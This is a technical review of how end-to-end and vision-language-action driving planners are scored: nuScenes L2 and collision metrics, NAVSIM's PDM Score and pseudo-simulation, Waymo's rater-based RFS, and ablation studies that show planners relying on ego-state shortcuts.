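The same plan gets less than half the error under the second rule, and the gap is nearly as large in published results. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists the planner PARA-Drive at 0.83 metres under UniAD's rule, which it calls "MAX", and 0.48 under ST-P3's, which it calls "AVG". *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.42 and 0.26 metres for its own model, VLA-World.

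UniAD is the most confusing case because three figures circulate for it. The original 2023 result is 1.03 metres under its own rule. Later papers quote 0.66 metres, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) obtained in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* by scoring the output of UniAD's published weights with the averaging rule. They also trained a version whose planner receives the ego state directly, and it scored 0.46. A version without any ego state scored 1.03 under the averaging rule, coincidentally the same number as the original result under the other rule.

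These numbers are easy to mix up. The VLA-World paper has separate columns for the two rules, but the UniAD figures in its "UniAD metrics" columns come from Li and colleagues, who used averaging. VLA-World's 0.42 and UniAD's 0.46 therefore follow different rules, and comparing them directly makes VLA-World's advantage look smaller than it is. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from NVIDIA, deliberately avoids ranking results across incompatible protocols.

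Li and colleagues found that ST-P3's official code used partly wrong recordings of the human driver's path in both training and testing, so the error published for ST-P3 is unreliable as a baseline.

Collision rates vary even more. The usual program draws the other road users onto a top-down grid, places a box for the ego vehicle at each planned waypoint, and counts a collision if the box touches an occupied cell. With cells of 0.5 metres, a parked car can take up more space on the grid than on the road. When Zhai and colleagues ran the human drivers' paths through this check, about 2% counted as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. With cells of 0.6 metres, the share in the validation set rose to 3.0%. Li and colleagues use cells of 0.1 metres for this reason. *SparseDrive* (2024) drops the grid and compares the vehicles' outlines directly. It also turns the ego vehicle's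 box as the path bends, which earlier code did not.

The choice of collision-checking program can reverse the ranking of two planners. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, replaced UniAD's learned planner with a hand-written one that used the same camera-based perception. The hand-written planner collided more often than the learned one on UniAD's check (0.75% against 0.28%) but less often on the check by Li and colleagues (0.14% against 0.53%). Most of the extra collisions on UniAD's check came from two scenes in which the ego vehicle was standing still and the program put the vehicle's box in the wrong place.

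Models' collision rates often differ by very little. Zhai and colleagues point out that the gap between 0.19% and 0.14% amounts to two or three of the 4,819 samples in their test. The standard rate also ignores the edge of the road, and *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows plans that cross it and still have a collision rate of zero.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

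The figures below all use the averaging rule, so they are roughly comparable.

| Model | Date | Mean L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, published weights | 2023 | 0.66 m |
| UniAD, ego state also given to the planner | 2023 | 0.46 m |
| EMMA, starting from random values instead of Gemini | October 2024 | 0.37 m |
| EMMA | October 2024 | 0.32 m |
| EMMA, with Waymo's internal data | October 2024 | 0.29 m |
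| VLA-World | April 2026 | 0.26 m |
| PixelPilot | July 2026 | 0.30 m |

EMMA's error is half of UniAD's, but most of that drop has causes other than the language model. EMMA receives the ego state as text, and giving UniAD's planner the same kind of information removes 0.20 of the 0.34 metres between them. Starting from Gemini, which was pretrained on web data, reduced EMMA's error by 0.05 metres. A small network with no camera input has an error of 0.35 metres.

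Progress has been slow since. Waymo's internal planning data contains about 1,300 times as many training examples as nuScenes, but pre-training on it lowered EMMA's error by only 3 centimetres. PixelPilot, published almost two years later, has the same error as EMMA. Its training data combines nuScenes with about 24,000 samples from Waymo's public dataset, and Tang and colleagues report that its error rises by 6 centimetres without the Waymo samples. That increase is larger than the gap between any two of the three newest entries in the table.

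Tang and colleagues list an even lower error, 0.20 metres, for AutoDrive-R², another VLA model, but print it in grey because the model calculates the path from the ego state with equations of motion. That is a good way to lower the error on a dataset where most cars continue much as before. Look's hand-written planner had a lower L2 error than UniAD's learned planner under both rules (0.74 against 0.95 metres under UniAD's). Look attributes this partly to its planner starting from the car's measured speed and acceleration.

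### What a few centimetres can mean

PixelPilot leads EMMA by 2 centimetres, and what that gap can consist of depends on how much weight the averaging rule gives each waypoint. The error at half a second enters all three averages, while the error at three seconds enters only the last, as one of six waypoints. The two waypoints in the first second therefore carry 61% of the weight in the final score, the two in the next second 28%, and the two in the last second 11%. The rule gives most weight to the part of the path that the car's current speed largely determines, and least to the part where a wrong decision would show.

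A 2-centimetre lead could therefore come from a final waypoint that is 36 centimetres closer to the human's, with no difference anywhere else. It could also come from just 1% of the samples, about 60, if one model's error were 2 metres larger in those and the two models' plans were identical in the rest. Those samples might be the only ones in which a pedestrian stepped into the road.

Like the training losses, the score does not reflect an error's consequences. A plan that follows the human's line exactly but is 0.24 m/s (just under 1 km/h) too slow scores 0.30 metres, the same as PixelPilot's average. A plan at the right speed that drifts sideways by 0.24 m/s also scores 0.30 metres. After three seconds it is 72 centimetres to one side, enough to hit a parked car that the human had passed with half a metre to spare.

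### The case for measuring distance

Critics of the metric accept that it has advantages, and Li and colleagues begin one of the main critiques of nuScenes planning scores by describing them. Recorded drives provide real images, real traffic and complicated situations that are hard to simulate convincingly. A developer can also compute the distance to the human's path on any log without adding labels.

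Open-loop scoring also takes little compute. One pass over nuScenes requires 6,019 plans and some arithmetic, whereas Ling and colleagues needed about 2,000 GPU hours for their repeated simulator runs with SimLingo. The results are repeatable when everyone uses the same code. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a shared framework to reproduce the published L2 errors of two nuScenes VLA models to within 0.01 metres, both with the released weights and after retraining. The disagreements between published figures thus come mostly from differing rules and inputs, which researchers could standardise.

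Large differences in error are informative. The general-purpose model on which PixelPilot is based had an error of 1.92 metres before any training on driving and 0.46 metres after the first training stage. A planner that is almost two metres off on mostly straight roads has clearly not learned to drive them. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop testing on similar grounds. UniAD's error, measured by its own rule, is 0.98 metres on straight stretches, 1.27 on right turns and 1.48 on left turns, so the metric does reflect harder situations when the test set contains enough of them. The paper attributes the problems with open-loop testing to the choice of test data and metrics, and argues that its speed helps in developing models.

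Sun and colleagues consider displacement a useful measure of how well a model imitates a driver, but not enough by itself to judge safety. Measuring imitation may be sufficient for a developer comparing two versions of the same model, but it is a weaker basis for ranking models from different groups, which is how papers have mostly used displacement. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), nuScenes is still the benchmark that papers on driving VLA models report most often, but NAVSIM replaced it as the standard open-loop test starting in 2025.

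## Scores built from traffic rules and human ratings

Two newer scores can give full marks to a plan that differs from the human driver's path. The NAVSIM benchmark computes its PDM Score (PDMS) by running a short simulation of the plan and checking for collisions, driving off the road and other faults. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a plan with several paths that people have rated.

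### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM moves the ego vehicle along a single four-second plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Ten times per simulated second, a controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the plan, and a simple model of a car's motion updates the ego vehicle's position. A program then calculates five sub-scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

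PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions don't count, for example when another car runs into the ego vehicle while it is standing still.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
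- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any step, the ego vehicle would hit another road user within a set short time by holding its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules and receives the true positions of everything in the scene. EP cannot exceed 1, and low progress costs nothing where PDM-Closed itself would move less than 5 metres.

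Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a plan with a zero in either gets a zero overall. The table shows three plans.

| Plan | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely at a normal speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Covers the same distance but hits a cyclist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Drives safely but very slowly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.71 |

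The third plan covers a third of the first plan's distance but scores almost three quarters as much. A car that never moved would still get 7/12, or 0.58. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Bench2Drive, where one of the two scoring protocols multiplies the Driving Score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly.

In the earlier example, a car moving at 10 m/s approaches a crate 20 metres ahead. If PDM-Closed could cover 40 metres in four seconds, the PDMS would be about 1.0 for a swerve to either side that stays on the road and within the comfort limits, 0.74 for braking to a stop after 15 metres, and 0.29 for driving into the crate. The crash has the lowest PDMS because its NC is 0.5 and its TTC is 0, but its L2 error was lower than that of braking or a swerve to the right.

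Results depend on details of the calculation here too. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) found that NAVSIM's released code also multiplies by a factor for driving in the correct direction, which the published formula leaves out. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) computes PDMS without that factor. It also points out that the code combines the sub-scores for each of the 12,146 test scenes before averaging, so the average sub-scores in a paper don't multiply out to its PDMS. For iDriveVLA, a leading planner, the averages give 93.8 (papers report the score out of 100), while the actual PDMS is 94.95. The two differ because faults tend to occur in the same scenes. For example, a car that collides usually fails the TTC check as well.

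The human drivers score 94.8 and lose points almost entirely on progress, where they average 87.5. They have perfect marks for collisions, staying on the road and TTC because NAVSIM's developers removed every scene in which the human's PDMS was below 0.8, and failing any of these three checks limits the score to 0.58 or less.

### NAVSIM v2 and views rendered in advance

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM v2, which changes both the formula and the test. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out the extended score, EPDMS, in full. With separate symbols for the two comfort terms, it is:

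EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC stands for driving in the correct direction and TLC for obeying traffic lights, which the first version did not check. LK is lane keeping. HC (history comfort) accounts for the car's motion before the plan starts, and EC (extended comfort) compares plans made at successive moments. The weight of progress falls from 5/12 to 5/16, so the very slow plan above gets 0.78 instead of 0.71 if it passes every other check.

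The extended score also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This is reasonable when, for example, the human briefly entered the opposite lane to pass a stopped van. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the waiver could hide real failures, because human drivers make mistakes.

The larger change is a second stage, which checks whether a model can continue from a position the human driver never reached. Cao and colleagues call the two-stage method pseudo-simulation. The first stage resembles the original test, except that other vehicles react to the ego vehicle using a simple rule for keeping their distance. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

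For the second stage, the developers built a three-dimensional reconstruction of each scene from its recording and used it to prepare camera images in advance. The images show the view from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road. The model plans another four seconds from each one. With about 12 positions per scene, plus the first-stage plan, a scene requires about 13 plans, compared with 80 in an eight-second closed-loop run.

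A view counts for more if it is close to the place where the first plan ended. A view at distance d gets the weight

w = exp(−d² / (2 × 0.1))

and the program then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the first plan ends level with one row of views and 10 centimetres to the left of the middle one. The middle view gets 60% of the weight, the next one to the left 28% and the next one to the right 10%. If the model scores 0.9 from every view except the one on the right, where it drives off the road, the second stage gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The final score is the product of the two stages. With 0.9 in the first stage, it is 0.73.

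The model still receives images only from positions near the one its plan would reach. Because of the rescaling, the nearest views count in full even if the car ends up 2 metres from all of them.

Cao and colleagues checked whether the reconstructed images themselves lower the score. A planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on the real first-stage images, 61.0 on reconstructed images from the same positions, and 44.2 from the displaced positions. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar position, not the image quality. Reconstructing a scene takes one to two hours, and the method simplifies traffic by making simulated vehicles strictly follow the centres of their lanes.

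### Where the scores stand in late 2026

*Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces iDriveVLA and compares it with earlier planners on the original NAVSIM test. The table shows selected results.

| Driver | No at-fault collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| AutoVLA | 98.4 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| PDM-Closed, given true positions | 94.6 | 99.9 | 89.1 |
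| DrivoR | 99.0 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| ChainFlow-VLA | 99.2 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| iDriveVLA | 98.9 | 92.9 | 94.9 |
| Human | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

iDriveVLA scores slightly higher than the human because it covers more ground. Its extra progress is worth about 2.3 points, which makes up for its faults. It caused a collision in at least 130 or so of the test scenes and left the drivable area in about 85, while the human drivers did neither. The lead of 0.15 points is worth 18 scenes with full marks out of 12,146.

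The best planners have little room to improve on most sub-scores. Comfort is at or near 100 for nearly all of them, and the collision and drivable-area scores are close to 99. They differ mainly in progress, which accounts for less than half of the weighted average. Some of the gains come from extra training data. DrivoR, the camera-only planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026), rises to 94.6 with 134,000 added simulated samples. iDriveVLA also uses that many simulated samples, and scores 94.4 when trained without them.

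Random variation between training runs is as large as many of the gaps between planners' scores. NAVSIM's developers trained the TransFuser planner three times from different random starting values, and it scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. The four best planners in He and colleagues' comparison score within half a point of each other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a single headline score is now weak evidence of which method is better, and they recommend harder test scenes.

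Many recent planners, including DrivoR, also generate a set of candidate plans and choose one by predicting the sub-scores. He and colleagues calculated that DrivoR would score 99.21 if it always chose its best candidate, against the 93.67 it achieves. On these scenes, what holds it back is mostly the choice between plans, since good ones are nearly always available. (Some developers go further and use PDMS as a training reward.)

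Scores labelled "NAVSIM v2" are harder to compare. Many papers apply the extended formula to the original test scenes and skip the second stage. *SimVTA* (2026) reports 88.2 this way. He and colleagues report 87.4, but they used an older version of the code that lacks a correction to the rule about human violations. Cao and colleagues advise against reporting such scores because small differences in the set-up can change the result.

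A model with a higher total score can still do worse on particular skills. In He and colleagues' comparison, iDriveVLA has the highest extended score, 87.4, just ahead of another VLA model, LaST-VLA, at 87.1. But iDriveVLA broke the traffic-light rule in 3.2% of scenes, compared with 0.3% for LaST-VLA, and its lane-keeping score was lower, at 85.3 compared with 96.6.

The official two-stage test, navhard, has 450 difficult real scenes and 5,462 prepared views. Scores on it are much lower than on the one-stage test and more spread out. In March 2026 DrivoR scored 54.5 and PDM-Closed scored 56.6, even though PDM-Closed receives the true positions of other road users. Scores are lower partly because the two stages are multiplied, so a planner with 0.74 on each gets only 0.55. Planners also do worse from the displaced positions in the second stage. DrivoR passed the lane-keeping check in 94.8%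 of first-stage cases and 56.0% of second-stage cases. Yang and colleagues list two VLA models, EponaV2 and SpanVLA, that are 2.5 points apart on the one-stage extended score (88.9 and 86.4) and 11.9 apart on navhard (52.0 and 40.1).

### WOD-E2E and its rated paths

NAVSIM's scenes are harder than average, but most of them still show ordinary traffic. For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues searched for rare events in 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving. Automatic rules and a language model picked out about 0.1% of those miles, and human reviewers kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the total. The dataset has 4,021 segments, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. They include scenes with animals on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking a lane.

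A labeller watches each segment and marks the moment when the event is visible and the car has begun to react. The ego state given to the model may therefore already include the start of the right manoeuvre. A prediction model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Raters choose three of these, including at least one they consider appropriate, and score each out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient driving, and can deduct more if several problems occur together. The best path in a scene always has a rating of at least 6. Waymo has published the ratings for the validation segments but keeps those for the test segments private.

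### How RFS turns ratings into a score

RFS compares the plan with each rated path at three seconds and at five seconds. Around the rated position at each time is a rectangle, the trust region. If the planned position is inside it, the plan gets the path's full rating. Outside it, the rating shrinks quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

m = max(Δ_lng / τ_lng, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

Δ_lng and Δ_lat are the plan's distances from the rated position along the road and to the side. The limits τ_lng and τ_lat are 4.0 and 1.0 metres at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They are smaller at low speed. Below 1.4 m/s they are half as large, from 11 m/s upwards they apply in full, and in between the factor rises in a straight line:

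scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4)

where v is the speed at the start of the rated path. For each of the two times, the program keeps the highest score from the three rated paths. It averages the two results and raises anything below 4 to 4.

Suppose the car is moving at 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) and a cyclist ahead begins to wobble. Raters give 9 to a path that moves left around the cyclist, 7 to one that slows and stays behind, and 2 to one that continues straight and passes very close. At this speed the scale is 0.75, so the limits are 3.0 metres lengthwise and 0.75 metres sideways at three seconds, and 5.4 and 1.35 metres at five.

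A model plans to move left, but later than the best path does. At three seconds it is 1.5 metres behind that path and 0.9 metres to the right of it. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.2, so m is 1.2 and the score is 9 × 0.1^0.2 = 5.7. At five seconds it is 2.7 metres behind and 0.4 metres to the side, which is inside the region, so it earns the full 9. If neither of the other paths gives a higher value, the plan's RFS is (5.7 + 9) / 2 = 7.3.

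Now suppose another model plans to stop well behind the cyclist. If its path is too far from the one that slows down, it gets the floor score of 4. A third model plans the dangerous straight path, a near miss rated 2, but the floor raises its score to 4, the same as the cautious stop.

Even next to a path rated 10, a plan gets the minimum score once its distance from that path is 1.4 times the limit at both time points. At higher speeds, that means 1.4 metres to the side at three seconds. The score doesn't depend on any part of the plan before three seconds or between the two time points. A plan can't score higher than the best rating in its scene, so even a perfect match often gets less than 10. In a junction scene with a cable car, for example, the best path was rated 8.

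### What the RFS results show

To check that RFS measures something useful, Xu and colleagues gave their baseline, NaiveEMMA, abilities they expected to help in rare situations. They scored each version on an internal test set.

| Model | RFS |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.14 |
| + training on WOD-E2E | 7.22 |
| + several cameras | 7.30 |
| + sampling several answers | 7.39 |

The score rose at each step, which matches its designers' judgement about which models should be better. This is modest support for RFS, because the increases are small, Xu and colleagues give no margin of error, and the experiment has no separate measure of driving quality, such as collisions in a simulator.

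On the public leaderboard, the models with a detailed report scored between about 7.5 and 8.0. Poutine, a VLA model, had the highest score in that group, 7.99. AutoVLA, another VLA model, scored 7.56, barely more than the 7.54 of Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network that uses three front cameras and no language model. Xu and colleagues attribute part of Poutine's lead to training with RFS as the reward, while AutoVLA's reward was ADE.

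Across 19 submissions, Xu and colleagues found that models with a lower ADE tended slightly to have a higher RFS. WayNet had one of the lowest errors, about 2.8 metres, but a much lower RFS than most other entries. HMVLM, a VLA model, had a larger error than many others but one of the highest RFS scores. Such disagreement is expected where several paths are acceptable, but it doesn't prove that RFS is the better measure, because it could also come from errors in the RFS ratings or tolerances.

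### What each score misses

Xu and colleagues criticise PDMS because it needs labelled positions and future movements for every road user. Rare events often involve things that are hard to label, such as a flock of birds. If the birds have no label, a plan that drives into them loses no points. Their other main objection is that PDMS treats leaving the road as a failure even when it avoids a crash. A plan that puts two wheels on the verge to miss a falling scooter can score zero, the same as a plan that hits a pedestrian.

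NAVSIM's choice of scenes partly hides this problem. If the human driver left the road in an emergency, the human scored zero and the developers removed the scene. NAVSIM v2 waives the penalty if the human also left the road, but a model that leaves the road when the human braked still gets a zero.

Xu and colleagues also argue that PDMS gives too much weight to progress and comfort. The objection is weaker for comfort, which makes up 2 of the 12 parts. A plan that swerves violently to avoid an accident loses at most 0.17 for discomfort, while one that hits another road user loses its whole score. Progress matters more because it separates most of the leading planners.

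RFS doesn't require labeling every object, because the raters judge the scene themselves, but its scores depend on which three paths they rated. In one scene that Xu and colleagues show, the rated paths stay in the lane or change lanes, and the model's plan to drive fast between the two gets a 4, although nobody rated it. In another, the model turns right where all the rated paths turn left, and this clear mistake also gets a 4. Rating more paths per scene would reduce the problem, but people would have to judge each one. PDMS avoids this problem because its program can check any path against the same rules.

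Like L2 error, RFS can't show whether a model would recover after drifting off course. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept WOD-E2E open-loop because of the cost of simulating cameras realistically.

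## Experiments that remove or alter an input

Researchers can measure how much a planner depends on an input by removing it or replacing it with a false one. The most extreme version is a blind baseline, a planner that never receives camera images. If it scores as well as planners with cameras, a good score on that benchmark doesn't show that a planner responds to what is on the road.

### Planners without cameras

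Zhai and colleagues built the best-known blind baseline for nuScenes, AD-MLP, in 2023. It receives only 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its current speed and acceleration (forwards, sideways and in turning), and a three-way navigation command. A network with two hidden layers and about 280,000 parameters turns them into six waypoints. They added the inputs one group at a time:

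| Inputs | Mean L2 error |
|---|---|
| Past positions and headings | 0.97 m |
| + acceleration | 0.49 m |
| + speed | 0.35 m |
| + command | 0.29 m |

The full version had a lower error than VAD, a camera-based planner from the same year, whose error was 0.37 metres. Adding the command reduced the error by 6 centimetres, partly because the command is derived from the path the human went on to drive.

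Li and colleagues also objected that AD-MLP's past positions come from a human driver, whereas a model that drives would have only its own, possibly worse, history. Their version, Ego-MLP, drops the past positions and keeps speed, acceleration, heading and command. They compared it with camera-based planners and with a baseline that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The camera-based planners included their own simple model, BEV-Planner, which builds a top-down feature map from the images and has no parts for detecting cars or lanes. All errors are calculated with the averaging rule.

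| Planner | Camera images | Ego state | Mean L2 error | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at constant speed | no | speed only | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| BEV-Planner | yes | no | 0.55 m | 4.26% |
| BEV-Planner++ | yes | yes | 0.35 m | 3.16% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |

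Giving VAD the ego state reduced its error by 0.88 metres. BEV-Planner++ takes the same inputs as Ego-MLP plus images from six cameras, and its error was the same. The constant-speed rule, which involves no learning, had a lower error than VAD without the ego state.

The explanation lies mostly in the data. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where the car's path over the next three seconds can be predicted almost entirely from its current speed and acceleration.

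Blind networks do worse on NAVSIM, which leaves out such easy scenes. In the NAVSIM developers' 2024 tests, a blind network given only speed, acceleration and command had a PDMS of 65.6, while TransFuser, which uses cameras and LiDAR, had 84.0. The gap shows that sensors matter on NAVSIM. A car that stands still scores about 58, so the blind network scored only about 8 points more than a stationary car.

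Many papers now list nuScenes results with and without ego status separately, but a method listed as "without" may still use the car's motion. *VLGA* (2026) lists VAD's error as 0.37 metres with ego status and 0.72 metres without it. Li and colleagues' measurements show that the 0.72-metre version still receives the car's motion when it builds its top-down map. Without that input, the error is 1.25 metres.

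### Plans that leave the road

L2 error and the usual collision rate don't account for the edge of the road, so Li and colleagues added a curb collision rate, the share of plans that touch a road boundary. Cars can cross some of the boundaries in nuScenes, so a small rate is normal.

On this measure, Ego-MLP did worse than VAD and UniAD, which both learn to map lanes during training. The difference grows with time. At three seconds, 6.6% of Ego-MLP's plans touched a boundary, compared with 3.2% of UniAD's and 15.7% of the constant-speed rule's.

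Camera input alone doesn't keep a planner on the road. BEV-Planner, which uses cameras, touched road boundaries more often than Ego-MLP, which has no camera input. When Li and colleagues also trained BEV-Planner to map lanes, its curb collision rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. Choosing between the two versions by L2 error would therefore have favoured the one that hit curbs more often.

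A stationary car never hits a curb, so the curb collision rate has to be read together with the other scores. UniAD originally adjusted its finished plans to avoid other road users, which lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised its curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues tested which inputs a planner with cameras uses, because a blind baseline shows only what a benchmark requires. They took the released version of VAD, which receives both images and the ego state, and altered its inputs without retraining it.

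| Change to the input | Mean L2 error | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Snow added to the images | 0.45 m | 2.82% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 1.23% |
| Speed set to 100 m/s | 208 m | 27.0% |

With blank images, VAD's scores for detecting objects and mapping lanes fell to zero, but its planned path was on average only 9 centimetres farther from the human driver's. The images did contribute something, since without them curb collisions rose by half and the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%.

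False speeds had a far larger effect. Halving the speed and raising it by half led to almost the same error, and setting it to zero led to nearly twice that error. This would be expected if the length of the planned path is roughly proportional to the input speed. VAD still received intact images and detected objects as well as before, but the images did not make up for the false speed.

### Why training favours the shortcut

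A made-up example shows how this kind of shortcut learning arises. Suppose the driver keeps a steady speed in 95 of 100 recorded moments and brakes in the other five, and that braking shortens the path by an average of 3 metres. A model that always plans to keep the current speed has an average error of 0.15 metres. Learning to recognise brake lights, red lights and pedestrians can remove at most that 0.15 metres, and it is much harder than multiplying speed by time. Because training lowers the average loss, the model learns the easy rule first, which leaves little error for further training to reduce.

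Li and colleagues saw signs of this in BEV-Planner. The version with the ego state reached a low training loss much sooner than the version without it. Its top-down feature map was active mainly right around and behind the car, while the other version's map was active ahead of the car, where the relevant road is.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described this problem before VLA models existed, using the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that can see the light learns to brake when it is on, which fits the recordings closely. When the model drives, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so the model can't use it to decide when to start braking. A model trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead. An extra input can therefore make a model drive worse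 even while improving its fit to the training data.

A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so a model can predict the recorded action well by repeating the previous one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, found that models that receive several past observations tend to learn this repetition. To prevent this, they trained a second network to recover the previous action from the model's internal features, and trained the model to make that recovery fail. A model that repeats its previous action brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. It can also stay stopped at a green light, because a car that was stopped a moment ago is usually still stopped.

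Some models receive route points, which allow a different shortcut. Steering towards a point is easier than working out from an image where the lane goes, so these models may steer towards a point even when that point is off the road.

### Tests on VLA models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that VLA models depend heavily on the ego state, even though they start from networks that already recognise objects, which might have made them less dependent on it.

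Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained general vision-language models to drive on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large dataset of recorded driving. They chose the samples so that only about a quarter show simple situations such as standing still. They also trained versions without some of the inputs. A version without images or written reasoning matched or exceeded the full version's planning scores. Removing the ego state, past motion and navigation information lowered the scores sharply, while removing the reasoning had little effect. Reinforcement learning with rewards for accurate positions and speeds left this pattern largely unchanged.

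Because Song and colleagues retrained each version, the result isn't caused by giving a trained model inputs unlike those it was trained on. But the result does depend on how well the models could use images. The camera images were scaled down and joined into a single grid, which may have made distances harder to estimate and distant objects harder to recognize.

Tang and colleagues compared PixelPilot, their model that marks waypoints in the camera image, with two VLA models that output coordinates in metres. The table gives the mean L2 error on nuScenes.

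| Model | Images and ego state | Images only | Ego state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | 0.33 m | 1.98 m | 0.36 m |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.30 m | 2.39 m | 0.36 m |
| PixelPilot | 0.30 m | 0.71 m | 0.90 m |

Without images, the errors of OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA rise by 3 and 6 centimetres, to about the same level as Ego-MLP, a network without a language model. With only images, their errors are several times the 0.55 metres of BEV-Planner, which was trained on images alone. The images therefore contain much more information about the path than these two models use.

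PixelPilot shows the opposite pattern, and Tang and colleagues conclude that its plans rest on visual understanding. The result does show that PixelPilot depends on the images. However, its error of 0.90 metres with the ego state only is worse than that of driving straight at constant speed. A planner that used speed well would do better, so PixelPilot may be unable to plan without an image in which to mark its waypoints.

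Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 without retraining it. They ran the model on 120 recorded clips with all its inputs, then with one input removed or replaced, and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the motion history shifted the path along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the reasoning text had the smallest effect. On 120 clips of unusual situations, such as roadworks and dense crowds, the history still had about twelve times the effect of the images. The imbalance was specific to speed. The images had a much larger effect on sideways movement, relative to the history, so Alpamayo 1.5 does use its cameras to steer.

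General vision-language models also tend to accept a speed given to them as a number. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) asked several of them to sort the ego vehicle's speed into one of three classes. A correct speed in the prompt improved every model's answers. With a speed from a wrong class, the models did worse than random guessing, which means that they mostly followed the false number instead of checking it against the images. Driving VLA models start from networks of this kind, though the models tested here were not trained driving planners.

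The number of past camera frames seems to matter little in open-loop tests. *LightEMMA* (2025), which uses general vision-language models as planners on nuScenes, found that adding past frames brought negligible gains and slowed the models down. Its prompt already contained three seconds of the car's speed and curvature. Past frames could also show how other road users were moving, but on mostly quiet roads that rarely changes the right path.

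In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning on a single scene with texts that called for conflicting behaviour, and the path stayed the same. One scene can't show how often this happens, but the result agrees with the small effect that Cercola and colleagues measured on 120 clips.

In a larger test, Chembu and colleagues described a change to the scene in words, for example that a light had turned red, and compared the model's new path with a reference path for the changed scene. Alpamayo 1.5 had an average error of 1.31 metres in the original scenes and 2.70 metres when planning for a described change. Across models, some paths hardly changed, some swerved wildly, and others defaulted to a stop. The test is hard to interpret because the models were never trained to plan for an imaginary scene and because software generated the reference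 paths.

### How to read a removal test

Removing an input from a trained model tests how much that model relies on it, while training a new model without the input tests how much the task requires it. A trained model may react badly to a blank image because it was never given one in training, so a large error can exaggerate how much it normally relies on images. A retrained model avoids that problem, but it may learn to use the remaining inputs in ways the original never did. Ego-MLP shows that good nuScenes scores hardly require images, and the VAD tests show that one particular planner hardly used them.

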